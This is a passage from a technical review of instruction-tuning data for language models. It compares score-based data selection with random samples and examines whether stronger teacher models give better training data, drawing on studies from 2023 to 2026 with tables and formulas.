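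How dataset size is fixed matters just as much. Fixing the number of examples favours long responses, while fixing the total number of tokens favours short prompts. Fixing the number of response tokens would remove both advantages, but a dataset of long responses would then contain fewer tasks. The number of gradient steps also needs to be stated, since Zhao and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for 15 epochs and on the full dataset for three.

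Which selection method is better can also depend on the benchmark. In Han and Huang's tests of Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, selection by IFD scored higher than DEITA on AlpacaEval (7.6% to 5.3%) but lower on the difficult reasoning tasks of BBH (35.5% to 40.9%).

One testable claim is that a 7B model will score higher on MT-Bench after 15 epochs of training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses than on the 1,000 whose responses ChatGPT rated highest. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, this was true for LLaMA 2 but false for Mistral.

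## Whether selected examples beat a random sample

Papers on data selection often report that a model trained on a small subset of examples, selected by score, beats one trained on the full dataset. That result alone doesn't show that the selected examples were better, because a random subset of the same size might also have beaten the full dataset.

### What a random subset controls for

Let $F$ be the score of a model trained on the full dataset, $S$ the score with the selected subset, and $R$ the score with a random subset of the same size. The apparent gain from selection has two parts:

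$$S-F=(S-R)+(R-F)$$

Only $S-R$, the difference between the selected and random subsets, is due to the scoring method. The rest, $R-F$, is the effect of training on fewer examples than the full dataset, which requires no scoring. If the selected and random subsets both match the full dataset, the data were redundant and could have been cut without scoring. A random subset also controls for the number of gradient steps, as it did for AlpaGasus.

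An experiment from August 2026 shows how much the choice of control can change the conclusion. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. They scored 62,562 reasoning traces for signs of actually working through a problem, such as backtracking and checking, and kept the highest-scoring quarter.

| Training data | Benchmark score |
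|---|---|
| All 62,562 traces | 69.5 |
| 15,607 with the highest scores | 69.5 |
| 15,607 at random | 69.0 |

The quarter of the data selected by scoring did as well as the full dataset, but a random quarter (last row) did almost as well, so the scoring added little. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had predicted that the selected quarter would beat the random one by more than two points.

Half a point is also far too small to measure here. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4.4 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each side of a comparison needs about

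$$n\approx2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs. That is about 100 runs for the predicted two points and 1,600 for half a point. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the scoring helped, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

### Ten thousand examples from very large pools

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, comparing six selection methods with five random samples. One pool of data was OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources. The other was about 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. Each method picked 10,000 examples. Four of the methods score each example separately, including IFD and a method that takes the examples with the highest loss. The other two, DiverseEvol and ZIP, select for variety. Xia and colleagues left out methods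 that need a model such as GPT-4 to rate the data, because rating a million examples would cost too much.

They then averaged each trained model's scores on BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, WildChat | Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
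| Full pool | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Five random samples | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| Best of the six methods | 53.5 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| Worst of the six methods | 47.6 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 53.8 |

Xia and colleagues found no method significantly better than random. Their test seems to pool scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty, so it could easily miss a gain of a point or two. Counting wins across the table's 24 comparisons (six methods, two models and two pools) is more informative. A method no better than random selection would beat all five random samples about one time in six, or 4 times in 24. The methods did so 5 times, and DiverseEvol and ZIP accounted for 4 of those. In 10 of the 24 comparisons, the selected data did worse than every random sample.

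According to the paper's subtitle, random selection is "almost all you need". That is a fair description of how to choose 10,000 examples, but it doesn't mean that 10,000 are enough. The full pool beat every random sample in all four columns. With Llama 3 and OpenHermes, the GSM8K score was 73.2% with the full pool and between 53.9% and 59.7% with the random samples, so these pools were not redundant, at least for mathematics.

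Xia and colleagues also tried to add variety to the four methods that score examples one at a time, by grouping OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and taking the highest-scoring ones from each. This improved the highest-loss method by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Qwen2. But none of the four methods reached the average of the random samples with either model, so the added variety mostly recovered performance lost by selecting on scores.

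Choosing the longest examples from each cluster worked better. Llama 3 scored 56.2 with OpenHermes and 55.5 with WildChat, higher than with any random sample, while Qwen2's scores stayed within the range of its random samples. None of these benchmarks uses an LLM judge, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the result. However, the long examples also gave the models more text to learn from.

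### Rankings that change with the dataset and the budget

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested whether a selection method that works in one setting also works in similar ones. They selected subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four datasets, including Alpaca's, using AlpaGasus's ratings, IFD, DEITA and response length. They then trained LLaMA 7B, Alpaca's base model, on these subsets.

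On length-controlled AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random samples. IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly but the worst for choosing 10,000, so a developer who tested the methods with 5,000 examples would have picked the wrong one for 10,000.

Results also differed between benchmarks. Random samples did worst on MMLU but were competitive on a wider set of multiple-choice tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize the better of two responses, the full dataset beat every subset. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval, both common tests of instruction following, were almost unrelated to each other.

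In one control, Diddee and Ippolito drew random samples only from examples that no scoring method had selected. These samples usually did worse than everything else, so the scores carry some information, though they may be better at identifying poor examples than at ranking the rest.

Selection can also cost more than it saves:

| | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | WizardLM, 196,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
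| Rating every example with GPT-3.5, as for AlpaGasus | $13 | $50 |
| DEITA | $34 | $130 |
| IFD | $111 | $427 |
| Training on the full dataset | $16 | $216 |

For Alpaca, even the cheapest of these three methods saves almost no money, because training on the selected examples would add about $3 to the cost of selecting them. Picking the longest responses or sampling at random costs almost nothing. The three methods make more financial sense for larger datasets, or when a developer trains many models on the same subset.

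### A method that stayed ahead of random

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected data at the scale developers use, taking up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks for Llama 2 7B. In the first two columns, methods that could target a benchmark selected a separate dataset for each benchmark. In the last column, every method selected a single dataset for all seven.

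| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Similarity, small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Two of the rows are random baselines. About 70% of the large pool comes from a single source, and so does about 70% of a plain random sample. Sampling equally from each source, as far as supplies allow, added three points in the last column. A selection method can therefore beat the plain random sample but not the balanced one.

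IFD and the highest-loss method performed worse when the pool of examples was larger. A larger pool contains more outliers, such as garbled text, and a flawed score presumably ranks many of them at the top.

RDS+ (representation-based data similarity) improved with the larger pool. It works as follows:

1. A developer collects query examples from each task the model should do well. Ivison and colleagues used between 8 and 500 per task, and none of them were test questions.
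2. A language model reads every query and every example in the pool. Its last layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. A program averages an example's vectors, giving token $i$ of $L$ the weight $i/(1+2+\dots+L)$. In a four-token example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because the model has read more of the example by then.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between each query's average and each pool example's average. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction.
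4. The program goes through the queries in turn, adding the most similar example that it hasn't already chosen, and repeats this until the dataset is full. To build one dataset for several tasks, it scores each example by its highest similarity to any of a task's queries, then goes through the tasks in turn.

Taking turns among tasks matters because similarity scores tend to be higher for math problems than for AlpacaEval's instructions. When Ivison and colleagues averaged the scores across tasks instead, the result fell from 50.9 to 47.9.

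Training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+ matched training on the whole pool. But the team estimates that reading the pool takes as much computation as training on 1.9 million examples, so the method is worth the computation only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more.

RDS+ measures relevance rather than quality, and it has information that a random sample lacks, because its queries come from the same tasks as the tests. Ivison and colleagues also tried queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests unrelated to most of the benchmarks. On the first pool, this worked almost as well, scoring 50.4. On a second pool, built from the sources of Tulu 3, it scored 67.3, while random samples scored about 74.7 and ordinary RDS+ 76.1. The Arena Hard queries raised the AlpacaEval win rate but sharply lowered reading-comprehension scores. The method reliably finds examples that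 resemble its queries, so a developer has to know what the model will be used for.

### Coverage and difficulty

Random selection may do well because it preserves the variety of the pool. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested this idea by comparing random samples with samples chosen using five measures of difficulty. It used three multiple-choice datasets, with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The random samples were consistently competitive and often the best.

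To measure coverage, they sorted each dataset into clusters of similar examples. Let $P$ be the share of the full dataset in each cluster, $Q$ the share of the selected subset, and $M$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The divergence is 0 if the subset has the same mix of clusters as the full dataset and 0.69 if the two share no clusters. For a dataset split evenly among four clusters, a subset with shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% has a divergence of 0.05.

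Random samples always had the lowest average divergence. Across methods, divergence and accuracy had correlations between −0.71 and −0.90, so subsets with worse coverage tended to produce less accurate models. These correlations don't prove that coverage was the cause, since the hardest examples may also contain more mistakes.

Pandia and colleagues therefore built a method that considers only coverage. It makes as many clusters as the budget allows and takes one example from each. On the three single-task datasets, it did about as well as random selection, which already covers such data well. On the much more varied Tulu 3 collection, it beat every other method when the subsets were small. This is better evidence that coverage matters than the correlations are, because the method ignores difficulty.

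### Gains over random in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods do beat random samples. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) selected examples from the original Alpaca data. They computed a model's loss on each response twice, once with the instruction alone and once with the most similar example from the dataset added to the prompt. They kept the examples whose loss rose most with the addition, taking the rise as a sign that the model was weak at that kind of task.

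LLaMA 2 7B trained on the top 1% of Alpaca (520 examples) beat the same model trained on the full dataset in GPT-4's comparisons. It averaged 56.2% on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 55.3% for the full dataset and 57.4% for the top 10%. In a separate test with LLaMA 7B, random subsets of 1% to 15% all lost to the full dataset, so redundancy can't explain the gain. But that test used only GPT-4's comparisons. The selected examples also included more stories and explanations, which tend to teach a model to write the long answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

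Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, had a model answer each instruction five times and favoured instructions whose answers differed most in meaning. They selected instructions within 1,000 clusters to preserve coverage. They averaged scores on reasoning, knowledge and coding benchmarks over five training runs and used no LLM judge. Both models had already been instruction-tuned.

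| Model and pool | Full pool | Random 10,000 | Selected 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, step-by-step answers | 40.2 | 38.7 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WizardLM | 63.3 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, step-by-step answers | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.7 |

The selected data beat the random sample in every row, by 2.3 to 6.5 points. In the fourth row, the selected data beat the full pool by 5.0 points, but the random sample also beat the full pool by 2.7, so only 2.3 points of the gain come from the scoring.

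However, the method is sensitive to its settings. For Llama 3 and Alpaca-GPT4, using 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000 lowered the score from 50.9 to about 46, the same as a random sample. If the team used these benchmarks to choose the settings, the gain in this row would be exaggerated. The gains on the other pools are more reassuring.

In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3. Their method favors examples that cover concepts missing from the subset, gives more weight to those with high DEITA quality scores, and limits how many it takes from each range of lengths. They reported averages for six benchmarks with checkable answers and for three tests scored by an LLM judge.

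| Base model | Benchmarks: full | Random | Selected | LLM judge: full | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.0 | 61.5 | 63.2 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.0 | 75.8 | 80.3 | 33.0 | 38.9 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4 | 64.6 | 63.0 | 36.7 | 36.1 | 40.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 39.2 | 37.1 | 41.9 |

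On the judged tests, the selected examples beat the random sample by at least four points with every model. On the benchmarks, the lead was small for two Qwen models and absent for Llama and Mistral. The large lead for Qwen3 8B may be partly due to bad luck in its random run, which scored lower on MMLU than the 4B model's random run.

Length explains only some of the gain. With Qwen3 4B, Cui and colleagues compared the selected data with random samples that had the same mix of lengths, training each model three times. The selected data still led by 2.2 points on the average of both kinds of test. Choosing by quality score alone, with the same mix of lengths, accounted for 1.5 of those points. This is good evidence that a quality score can help, even in a collection its developers had already curated.

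### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples, the model trained on IFD's selection had an AlpacaEval win rate of 57.4%, compared with 43.2% for one trained on a balanced random sample. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test that rewards short answers, the IFD model scored 17.0 and the random-sample model 87.9. IFD would look successful in a study that used only AlpacaEval, but its average over all seven tests was well below that of the random sample.

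Chance is a less likely explanation for the positive results from 2026 than for the null results, because both 2026 teams repeated their main comparisons or important parts of them. Xia and colleagues drew five random samples but trained only one model per method and setting, which is too few to exclude a gain of a point or two. Each positive result also comes from the developers of the winning method, who had more reason than Xia and colleagues to find good settings for the method they were testing. Xia and colleagues had to simplify DiverseEvol to fit a million examples into memory, which may have weakened it.

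Whether selected examples beat a random sample also depends on the noise in the pool and the size of the budget. Suppose a test covers four topics equally, and a model scores 40% on each topic before training. Each correct example on a topic adds 0.4 points, up to 100 examples, and each wrong one subtracts 0.4. The pool is split evenly among the topics, and the budget is 400 examples. A filter removes every wrong example but selects unevenly, taking 160 examples from each of two topics and 40 from each of the other two.

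| Pool | Random 400 | Filtered 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the examples wrong | 40% | 68% |
| No examples wrong | 80% | 68% |

A random sample from the noisy pool has 50 correct and 50 wrong examples per topic, which cancel out. One from the clean pool has 100 correct examples per topic, and every topic reaches 80%. The filter and the examples it picks are equally good in both pools, and the filtered set brings two topics to 80% and two to 56%. Filtering therefore raises the average by 28 points in the noisy pool and lowers it by 12 in the clean one. With these numbers, filtering helps only if more than 15% of the pool is wrong.

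The filter's uneven selection across topics does less harm when more examples are selected. With 1,000 examples in the same proportions, the filter would pick 400, 400, 100 and 100, enough for every topic to reach 80%, and filtering the clean pool would do no harm.

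## Whether a stronger teacher gives better data

Data selection is limited to existing responses, but a developer can also have a better model answer the same instructions again. Wang and colleagues did this with the Self-Instruct data, using text-davinci-003 to rewrite the responses. GPT-4, released in March 2023, made it possible to do the same with Alpaca's data. In later experiments, the strongest available teacher was often not the best one for a small student.

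### GPT-4 answers the Alpaca instructions

Peng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, had GPT-4 write one answer to each of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. They then trained LLaMA 7B, the same model Stanford had used, on these answers with Stanford's training schedule. But GPT-4 received each instruction separately, while Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, had written its answers in batches and under a limit of 100 words. GPT-4's answers tended to be longer.

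Crowd workers compared the new student with Alpaca on the 252 instructions from Alpaca's first test. On helpfulness, the new student got 54.1% of the votes and Alpaca got 19.7%; the rest were ties. On honesty and harmlessness, most votes were ties, and Alpaca was slightly ahead. Training on GPT-4's answers apparently made the student more helpful but no more truthful, as one would expect from Gudibande and colleagues' work on imitation. However, voters who don't check facts will call many pairs a tie on honesty.

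The same voters rated the new student about level with GPT-4. This is no better evidence of equal ability than Alpaca's near tie with text-davinci-003. When GPT-4 scored answers to 80 other questions, the 7B student beat the 13B version of Alpaca but scored below GPT-4.

Peng and colleagues also measured word overlap with reference answers on about 9,000 further tasks, where Alpaca had the higher average. When the reference was very short, GPT-4 and its student often surrounded the right answer with chatty words, which lowered the overlap. Both did better than Alpaca on tasks with longer references. Training on GPT-4's responses changed the form of the student's answers, and whether that counted as an improvement depended on the test.

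### Larger teachers that taught less

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 teachers, from a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4. The students were five base models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. In each comparison, all the teachers answered the same 100,000 instructions. An LLM judged the students' answers, and the main score averaged their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with their win rate on Arena-Hard.

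In several families, a mid-sized teacher produced better students than a larger one. Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B beat the 405B model. The table shows results for a 4B student, Llama-3.1-Minitron, on a mixture of human-written and synthetic instructions:

| Teacher | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.2% | 13.1% | 16.2% |
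| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.9% | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5% | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.6% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.6% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

GPT-4's student came last by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's shorter responses led the student to give shorter answers, which the judges rated lower. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the student also came last when AlpacaEval controlled for it. Neither test measures factual accuracy, so the student may have been more accurate than these scores suggest.

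The differences within a family warrant some caution because Gemma 2 9B leads the 27B model by only 1.7 points, while changing the set of instructions moved the 9B model's result by 1.3 points. The results show that a teacher's size and benchmark scores are poor guides to how well its students will do, but not that smaller teachers are better, since the largest Qwen2.5 model was one of the two best teachers overall.

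The quality of individual responses mattered less than the choice of teacher. Xu and colleagues sampled five responses per instruction from Gemma 2 9B and used a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response, to pick the best and worst. The 4B student averaged 13.9% when trained on the best responses and 12.0% when trained on the worst. Replacing Gemma 2 9B with GPT-4 as the teacher lowered the average by about nine points.

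### Unfamiliar text or too little capacity

Xu and colleagues attribute their results to compatibility between teacher and student, and compare a mismatch to giving a college textbook to primary school pupils. They measure compatibility by the student's average loss on a teacher's responses before fine-tuning. Suppose two teachers both answer a question correctly. If the student assigns a typical probability of 0.5 to the tokens of one answer and 0.2 to the tokens of the other, its loss per token is 0.69 on the first and 1.61 on the second.

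A high loss means large changes to the student. Training pushes the student towards each of the teacher's tokens with a strength of one minus the probability the student gave that token, which is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.8 for the second. Some of the extra push may only teach the student to copy unfamiliar phrasing that doesn't help with the task, and it may also make the student worse at things the base model already does well.

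Xu and colleagues combined this loss with a reward model's rating of the responses. The combined score predicted which teachers would work best more accurately than almost all the alternatives they tried, including quality, difficulty and length alone. Students also tended to learn more from teachers in their own family. Gemma 2 2B did best when trained on responses from its own instruction-tuned version, but that teacher is of no practical use for building a better model than the instruction-tuned version itself.

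The textbook comparison suggests another explanation, that a small student lacks the capacity to reproduce what a large teacher does, however long it trains. In that case the loss would still be high at the end of training, whereas enough training should lower it if the text were only unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues' measure, taken before training, concerns unfamiliarity. If capacity were the main limit, Qwen2.5 72B should have been a bad teacher for students 18 to 48 times smaller, but it was one of the best.

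The student's capacity may matter more for reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small students did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers, and often learned more from shorter, simpler reasoning. Training on a mix of both kinds of example helped.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) studied the same gap in classical knowledge distillation. A better teacher improved the student up to a point, after which the student got worse as the teacher improved further. The paper attributes this to a difference in how well the two models can learn, not to the difference in size itself. The result supports the idea that a given student has a best teacher, but because the paper measured prediction loss on ordinary text, it doesn't show which teacher would be best for data like Alpaca's.

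### When a stronger teacher helps

Some tasks are so hard that a weak teacher produces no useful data. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) trained a 32B Qwen coding model to write proofs that Rust programs meet their specifications. A tool called Verus checks each proof automatically. The student first trained on 6.9 million short programs with verified proofs, then on records of a stronger model's successful attempts at harder proofs, including its reasoning and corrections.

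The student solved 39% of 560 tasks from real systems within 100 attempts each when trained on records from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15% when trained on records from OpenAI's o4-mini. When the models could also debug failed proofs, the figures were 49% and 22%.

Sonnet's advantage as a teacher may come from more than better proofs. It solved more tasks, so it probably supplied more examples, and its logs contained particularly detailed reasoning. o4-mini also had little to teach the student, which could already solve 15% of the tasks, the same share as o4-mini, before it was trained on either teacher's records.

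An experiment by Sun and colleagues went the other way, although it too used tasks with checkable answers. They trained Qwen3 4B by on-policy distillation on an existing collection of coding questions, with two different teachers. The table sets the experiments side by side, with scores for six coding benchmarks in the last two rows:

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | Student after |
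|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Rust proofs | o4-mini | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Rust proofs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 15% | 39% |
| Qwen3 4B, coding | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 41.8% | 28.7% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, coding | Qwen3 30B Instruct | 50.0% | 28.7% | 30.2% |

The 30B teacher was clearly better at programming than the 4B teacher, a later version of the student, but it raised the student's score by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.8 for the 4B teacher. The 4B teacher was far enough ahead of the student to be useful and presumably similar enough for the student to learn from.

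A stronger teacher also helps when it has the same size and pre-training as the weaker one. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two versions of the 7B model Olmo 3 as teachers. Training for one stopped after instruction tuning, while the other also went through preference training and reinforcement learning. Both answered the same 250,333 instructions, taken from users' conversations with chatbots.

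| Student | Test | Instruction-tuned teacher | Fully trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildBench | 32.6 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | WildBench | 39.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 35.8% | 47.0% |

These are large gains from the same number of examples. Preference training teaches a model to write answers that people or other models like, and LLM judges score both tests, so some of the gain probably comes from style. Still, the students made these gains through ordinary instruction tuning, without any preference training of their own.

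The experiments suggest that a teacher has to be clearly better than the student at the task, and that beyond this point similarity to the student can matter more than further strength. However, a large teacher from another family can still outperform a more similar one, as Qwen2.5 72B did. A developer would do better to try several teachers on a small sample than to rely on either size or similarity.

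### New examples from questions the student finds hard

A developer who already has a teacher can still change what it writes. In Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, the student's own weaknesses determine which examples the teacher produces. The method needs a student, a teacher and a seed set of questions:

1. The student answers the seed questions.
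2. A program scores each answer and picks the 1,000 questions that seem hardest for the student.
3. The teacher writes a new question modelled on each one, then answers it with step-by-step working.
4. The program adds the new examples to those from earlier rounds, resets the student to its original state and trains it on all of them. The next round starts with the retrained student.

In step 2, Kessler and colleagues mainly selected questions by the student's uncertainty, since selecting the ones it gets wrong would require known answers. They measured uncertainty as the student's average loss per token on its own answer, which is low if the student was confident of every token it wrote. On most of the datasets, the student tended to get the high-loss questions wrong.

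The tests covered two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers to make 24. The student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o was the teacher for every task except the Game of 24. In the baseline, seed questions were drawn at random, which amounts to generating a fixed dataset in advance. Random selection required 33% to 100% more examples to match the best selection method. That range slightly overstates the benefit of any single method, because the best one varied by task, though selecting by uncertainty did best overall.

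More elaborate ways of choosing questions did worse. Having the teacher grade the student's answers took far more resources and helped less, and choosing questions for variety was hardly better than choosing them at random. On the Game of 24, choosing questions with a reward model was worse than choosing at random, partly because the model gave higher scores to long responses.

When given a hard seed question, the teacher may write a simpler new one. For single examples, Kessler and colleagues found almost no relation between the difficulty of the seed and that of the new question. Across whole datasets the relation was strong, so choosing harder seeds did make the generated data harder on average.

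### Contrastive decoding between two versions of a teacher

Ichinose and colleagues changed the responses instead of the questions. They argue that a small student can't absorb a teacher's knowledge from instruction data, so any part of a response that only reflects that knowledge is noise. Their method tries to keep what the teacher learned in post-training and suppress what its base model could already do. The resulting dataset doesn't depend on a particular student, so it can be used to train many.

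The inputs are a set of instructions and two versions of the teacher, before and after post-training. At each position, a program scores every candidate token $v$ by how much more probable post-training made it:

$$s(v)=\log P_{\text{post}}(v)-\log P_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

It writes the token with the highest score and moves on. Used alone, this rule would favour odd tokens that both versions consider very unlikely. The program therefore considers only tokens whose probability in the post-trained version is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's. With $\alpha=0.06$ and invented probabilities, a response to "Give the opposite of the word 'hot'" might begin like this:

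| First token | After post-training | Before post-training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Great | 0.02 | 0.001 | Excluded, below 0.03 |

Ordinary decoding would most often produce "Cold". The contrastive rule produces "The", perhaps as the start of "The opposite of 'hot' is 'cold'", because post-training made that opening eight times as likely.

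There is also a mathematical reason to expect such text to teach post-trained behaviour. If post-training changed the parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, then to a first approximation

$$s(v)\approx\Delta\theta^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log P_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on token $v$ would move the base model. The rule therefore picks tokens that would move the base model the way post-training did. Ichinose and colleagues checked this by training Olmo 3's base model on contrastive responses and on ordinary ones. The cosine similarity between the resulting change and the real $\Delta\theta$ was 0.149 with contrastive responses and 0.132 with ordinary ones, a small difference in the predicted direction.

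In all nine pairings of three teachers with three students, students trained on contrastive responses scored higher on WildBench than students trained on the teacher's ordinary responses to the same instructions, by 3.6 points on average. They also scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval in eight of the pairings. Results on MT-Bench were mixed, even though the team had used that test to choose $\alpha$.

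The gain depends heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-4o as judge for seven of the pairs on 300 of the WildBench questions, the average gain fell from 3.8 points to 1.1, and two pairs showed almost no gain. The method also takes about three times as much compute as ordinary generation. All three tests measure how well a model chats, so they don't show whether suppressing a teacher's knowledge hurts a student on factual questions.

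An LLM judge rated the contrastive responses about as highly as the ordinary ones. If the gain is real, responses that seem equally good can differ in how much they improve the model trained on them, and a filter like AlpaGasus's would not have detected the difference.

### Training a model to write questions

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the student to write questions for on-policy distillation. Their method requires only the student and the teacher, with no seed questions or reference answers.

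For each question that the copy writes, the original student produces an answer, and a program compares the two models' probabilities at every token. The score at position $t$ is

$$s_t=\min\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the KL divergence between teacher and student over their most likely tokens, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale, and $\omega_t$ is the total probability the teacher gives to the student's top candidates. Including $\omega_t$ makes the reward depend on compatibility as well as disagreement. When teacher and student disagree strongly, the score is 0.9 if the teacher puts 90% of its probability on the student's top candidates, but 0.1 if it puts only 10% there, because the student probably can't follow the correction.

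The program adds up the scores and lowers the total for long answers and for questions that resemble others in the batch. After training, the copy writes a large set of questions. A program removes the faulty and repeated ones, and the original student trains on the rest.

For all six pairs of student and teacher, the learned questions beat an existing collection of real ones, by 1.1 to 3.2 points in mathematics and 1.0 to 5.5 in coding, averaged over three runs. When Sun and colleagues left compatibility out of the reward, accuracy fell on all three sets of competition problems they tested, by 6.2 points on one of them. Having the teacher write the questions without this training also worked less well than using a question writer fitted to the pair, even though the teacher was the stronger model. Repeating the process twice more with the improved student added only half a point.

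Better questions reduced the disadvantage of using a stronger teacher but did not remove it. With the 30B teacher, Qwen3 4B's score on the coding benchmarks rose from 30.2% with the existing questions to 35.7% with the better ones. With the weaker 4B teacher, it scored 39.6%.

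## How much skill distilled reasoning traces transfer

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long step-by-step working before it answers. The company also released six smaller models trained on text of this kind, which did very well on competition mathematics and programming. A program can check the answers to these problems, so a confident tone can't raise the scores as it might with a judge. These results are the best evidence against the view that a student model learns little more than its teacher's style.

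### DeepSeek's students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of 804,745 examples:

| Domain | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| General, such as writing and translation | 177,812 | 1,420 |

To make the reasoning examples, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 1,400 times as much text as Alpaca's responses and 29 times the largest amount Gudibande and colleagues used in their imitation experiments.

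DeepSeek trained each student for two or three epochs by ordinary instruction tuning, with no reinforcement learning. In the table below, MATH-500 tests competition math problems, GPQA Diamond PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench programming-contest problems.

| Student's starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
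| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
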